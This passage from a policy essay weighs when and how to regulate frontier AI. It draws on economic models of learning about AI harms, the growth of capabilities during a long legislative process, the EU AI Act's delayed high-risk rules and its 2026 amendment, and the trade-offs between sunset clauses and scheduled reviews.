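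The 40 and 60 years should not be taken as forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge a "huge amount of uncertainty" about their inputs. They got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider such estimates too unreliable for policy. The economic model also describes whole sectors adopting AI, so it doesn't cover an attack that a small group could carry out with a single AI model.

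Their example does show that a legislature may learn very little by simply waiting to see whether anything goes wrong. With their numbers, two years without a disaster reduce the probability of one from 20% to about 18.4%, and 20 such years reduce it to 8.4%.

Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage they might cause. One remedy is to leave low-risk sectors alone and keep it out of the most dangerous ones until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some rule of this kind would be better than no rule, but a regulator would need to know roughly which sectors are dangerous. The policy resembles Newsom's idea of regulating high-risk settings.

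### If people learn only through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the dangers at the same rate however much they use the technology. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that they learn only through use. In his model, the probability of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

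The table shows Gans's results for first-period adoption, compared with a world where nobody can learn. "Optimistic" means that AI seems worth adopting given what people know at the start.

| How people learn | Adoption is easy to undo | Adoption is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster or unchanged if pessimistic |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

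Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings 1 unit of benefit in each of two years and does 4 units of damage a year if it proves harmful. Without learning, full adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If people learn through use and can undo adoption, it is worthwhile up to a probability of 40%, because they can stop after a harmful first year. If they learn but can't undo adoption, it is often best to start with only part of the economy. At a 20% risk, AI should start in two-thirds of the economy, compared with all of it in the case without learning. At a 27% risk, it should start in about 45%, compared with none.

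The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because each may be right about different harms. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for products, such as drugs, that behave the same way in the market as in the laboratory, but thinks they work less well when people change their behavior in response to the technology. Laboratory tests could not show how AI tutors will affect students' motivation over ten years. They are better suited to the harms in SB 1047, because learning about those from real use would mean waiting for people to be harmed.

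Real use reveals some things that tests miss, including small accidents that are early signs of larger ones. A limited release to monitored customers can provide some of this information with much less risk than releasing the model's weights. This is a reason for rules that let developers release models to the public in stages.

Gans also cites a study of how the fear of regulation can affect innovation. Patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it emerged that product liability law might be extended, although software companies might react differently. Another study by the same economists found that industries can respond strongly to safety concerns by developing technologies that reduce the risk. Counting only the lost patents would therefore exaggerate the harm done by a rule.

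*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. Scaling up a technology may make a danger irreversible, while waiting delays its benefits. A limit on the technology's growth rate that adapts as people learn gives the best worst-case result, whatever the learning process turns out to be. Such a limit is attractive to a legislature that doesn't know whether Gans or Acemoglu and Lensman are right. But a regulator would have to choose what to limit, such as training compute or the number of users, and a limit on training compute alone would miss the gains from longer inference.

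*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers uncertainty about safety research. If lawmakers set a maximum risk, nobody knows when development can continue, and if they set a date for it to resume, nobody knows how much risk will remain by then. A six-month pause achieves little if researchers make no progress on safety in that time, so a law that imposes one should also specify who will do the research.

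### What two years of lawmaking means

Transformer assumed that legislation might take another 24 months after a warning sign. The growth of any steadily doubling quantity over such a period is easy to calculate:

growth = 2^(length of the process / doubling time)

The table compares a 24-month process with two shorter ones, for a capability that doubles every seven months and for one that doubles every four, which is close to the recent rate for time horizons:

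| Process | Length | Growth with a seven-month doubling time | Growth with a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's 2026 amendment of its AI Act, from proposal to effect | 8 months | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| From the veto of SB 1047 to the start of SB 53 | 15 months | 4.4 times | 13 times |
| Transformer's assumption | 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |

By this calculation, the models lawmakers study at the start of the process will be far less capable than the ones they regulate at the end. But a 64-fold longer time horizon doesn't make a model 64 times as dangerous. For a given attack, the first doubling might be the one that matters, or it might be that none of them do.

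Growth also affects how the risk is spread over the wait. Suppose the monthly risk of harm doubled every four months along with the capability, though nobody has shown that it does. About half of the total risk in a two-year wait would then fall in the last four months. Shortening the process from 24 months to 20 would roughly halve the risk, so even slightly faster legislation could be valuable.

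Transformer's proposal to pass a legal framework first and set the technical limits later would save some of this time. The framework could settle which agency is responsible, what information it can demand and how a company can appeal. A later amendment or agency rule would have much less to settle.

### The European Union's early rules

The European Union regulated AI earlier and more broadly than the United States, so its AI Act is a useful test of claims about early rules. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the draft lacked rules for the general-purpose models that now cause the most concern. Critics can cite that draft as evidence that early rules miss their target. But according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Parliament and the Council of member governments later added a chapter on these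 models. They did so before the law took effect in August 2024.

The rules for high-risk systems fared worse. These cover AI in sensitive fields such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following detailed technical standards. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

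On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules and amend other parts of the law. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started. In the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators blamed late standards and late national authorities for "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". They made these changes, among others:

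| Provision | Original law | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive fields | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2, 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
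| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

An independent guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, counts 11 changes and notes that legislators rolled back nothing that already applied. The duties for general-purpose models, including documentation and risk testing, kept their original dates. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for those models and instead pointed developers to a code of practice.

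The delay therefore affected the part of the law closest to what Newsom wanted. Regulating AI by the setting in which it is used requires standards that fit both recruitment software and a safety system in a machine, and Europe could not produce them in three years. Rules for a small number of frontier developers were easier to start on time, though that doesn't mean they work.

The postponement also means that more systems will be exempt, and it gives companies a reason to release products before December 2027. High-risk systems already on the market before the rules start are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

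### Costs and benefits in Europe so far

Most figures on costs are estimates. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission expects compliance to cost between €23,850 and €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. A company with ten such systems would pay about €240,000 to €400,000, which could be a serious burden for a small company but a minor expense for a large developer. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that its proposals could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers a whole package of digital laws, so it is of little use for estimating the costs of the AI Act alone.

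The law's benefits are even less certain. The high-risk rules have not taken effect, so nobody can yet measure how many unfair hiring decisions or accidents they prevent. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) adds that the law has no mechanism for assessing AI's benefits to society alongside its risks. Of the six problems the Commission listed when it proposed the law, only one was about failing to make the most of AI, and the Commission described it mainly in terms of Europe's competitiveness.

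This record partly supports both sides. Lofgren objected that SB 1047 would rely on guidance that didn't exist yet, and in Europe missing standards did make a law more expensive than its drafters had expected. Companies that prepared for August 2026 can't recover all the money they spent before the date moved. But early rules seem easier to change than feared. European legislators proposed and adopted a major amendment in about eight months, and it tightened some parts of the law as well as loosening others.

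The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), however, thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly postpone deadlines. That is a fair criticism of the high-risk rules, whose structure is largely the same. Postponing a deadline is much easier than admitting that a requirement was a mistake, so the amendment is only weak evidence that legislators would remove a rule that turned out to be useless.

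### Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

Lawmakers can make a rule easier to undo by including a sunset clause or a scheduled review. A sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the rule's supporters need a majority to keep it. A scheduled review requires someone to report on the rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force unless the legislature changes it, so opponents need a majority to repeal it.

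In the model, being able to repeal a rule lowers the expected cost of acting now. Suppose the legislature repeals the rule if research finds the AI models harmless, and that doing so saves half of the cost. With a 90% chance that they are harmless, the expected cost of acting falls from 10 units to 5.5. Waiting costs 5.8 units when *q* is 5%, so acting becomes the better choice even at this lower risk.

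A sunset clause can also end a rule that people still need. If the models are dangerous and there is a 10% chance that a deadlocked legislature lets the rule lapse, and we again assume a 50% chance of the full harm afterwards, the lapse adds about 5 units to the expected loss, more than the 4.5 units saved. Congress has often struggled to pass AI laws, so it would be taking a real risk if it put an early expiry date on a safeguard against mass-casualty attacks.

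An expiry date doesn't guarantee a careful review either. When Congress passed the Patriot Act, a surveillance and security law, after the September 11 attacks in 2001, it set 16 sections to expire. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Congress may have had good reasons, but the expiry dates didn't require anyone to show that the powers had worked.

The AI Act includes a mild sunset clause. The Commission can change some technical parts of the law, including the compute threshold for general-purpose models. It received most of these powers for five years from August 2024 and must report on them at least nine months before the period ends. The powers then renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Either body can revoke them at any time, but changes the Commission has already made stay in force. The law also requires a regular review of the list of banned practices,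 and the Parliament and Council cited that review when they added the two bans in 2026.

Five years is a long period for a power to update numbers that go out of date so quickly. A capability that doubles every four months would double 15 times in that period. SB 53's annual recommendations are better suited to this pace, although the legislature still has to act on them. A review could also follow an event, such as a serious incident or a test result above a stated level, instead of a fixed schedule.

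Reviewers need evidence, whatever the schedule. The EU's high-risk rules will produce almost no evidence of their effects before December 2027, so an earlier review could show little about whether they work. A law should therefore specify from the start what data the agency must collect, including the costs to companies and what happened to similar products that the rule didn't cover.

An expiry date after about two years seems sensible for a heavy rule, such as a ban on release or a license requirement, because a mistaken ban does more harm the longer it lasts and its supporters should have to show that it is still needed. The legislature could reduce the risk of an accidental lapse by letting the rule continue for a few months while a vote is pending. A yearly review without an expiry date better suits a light rule, such as a duty to report incidents, which imposes little burden and becomes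 more useful as the record gets longer.

Another drawback of temporary rules is that companies may put off expensive safeguards, such as security for model weights, if they expect the rules to lapse. Europe's postponement may lead some companies to expect another. Lawmakers can limit this problem by stating in the law what evidence would lead them to renew a rule, tighten it or let it expire.
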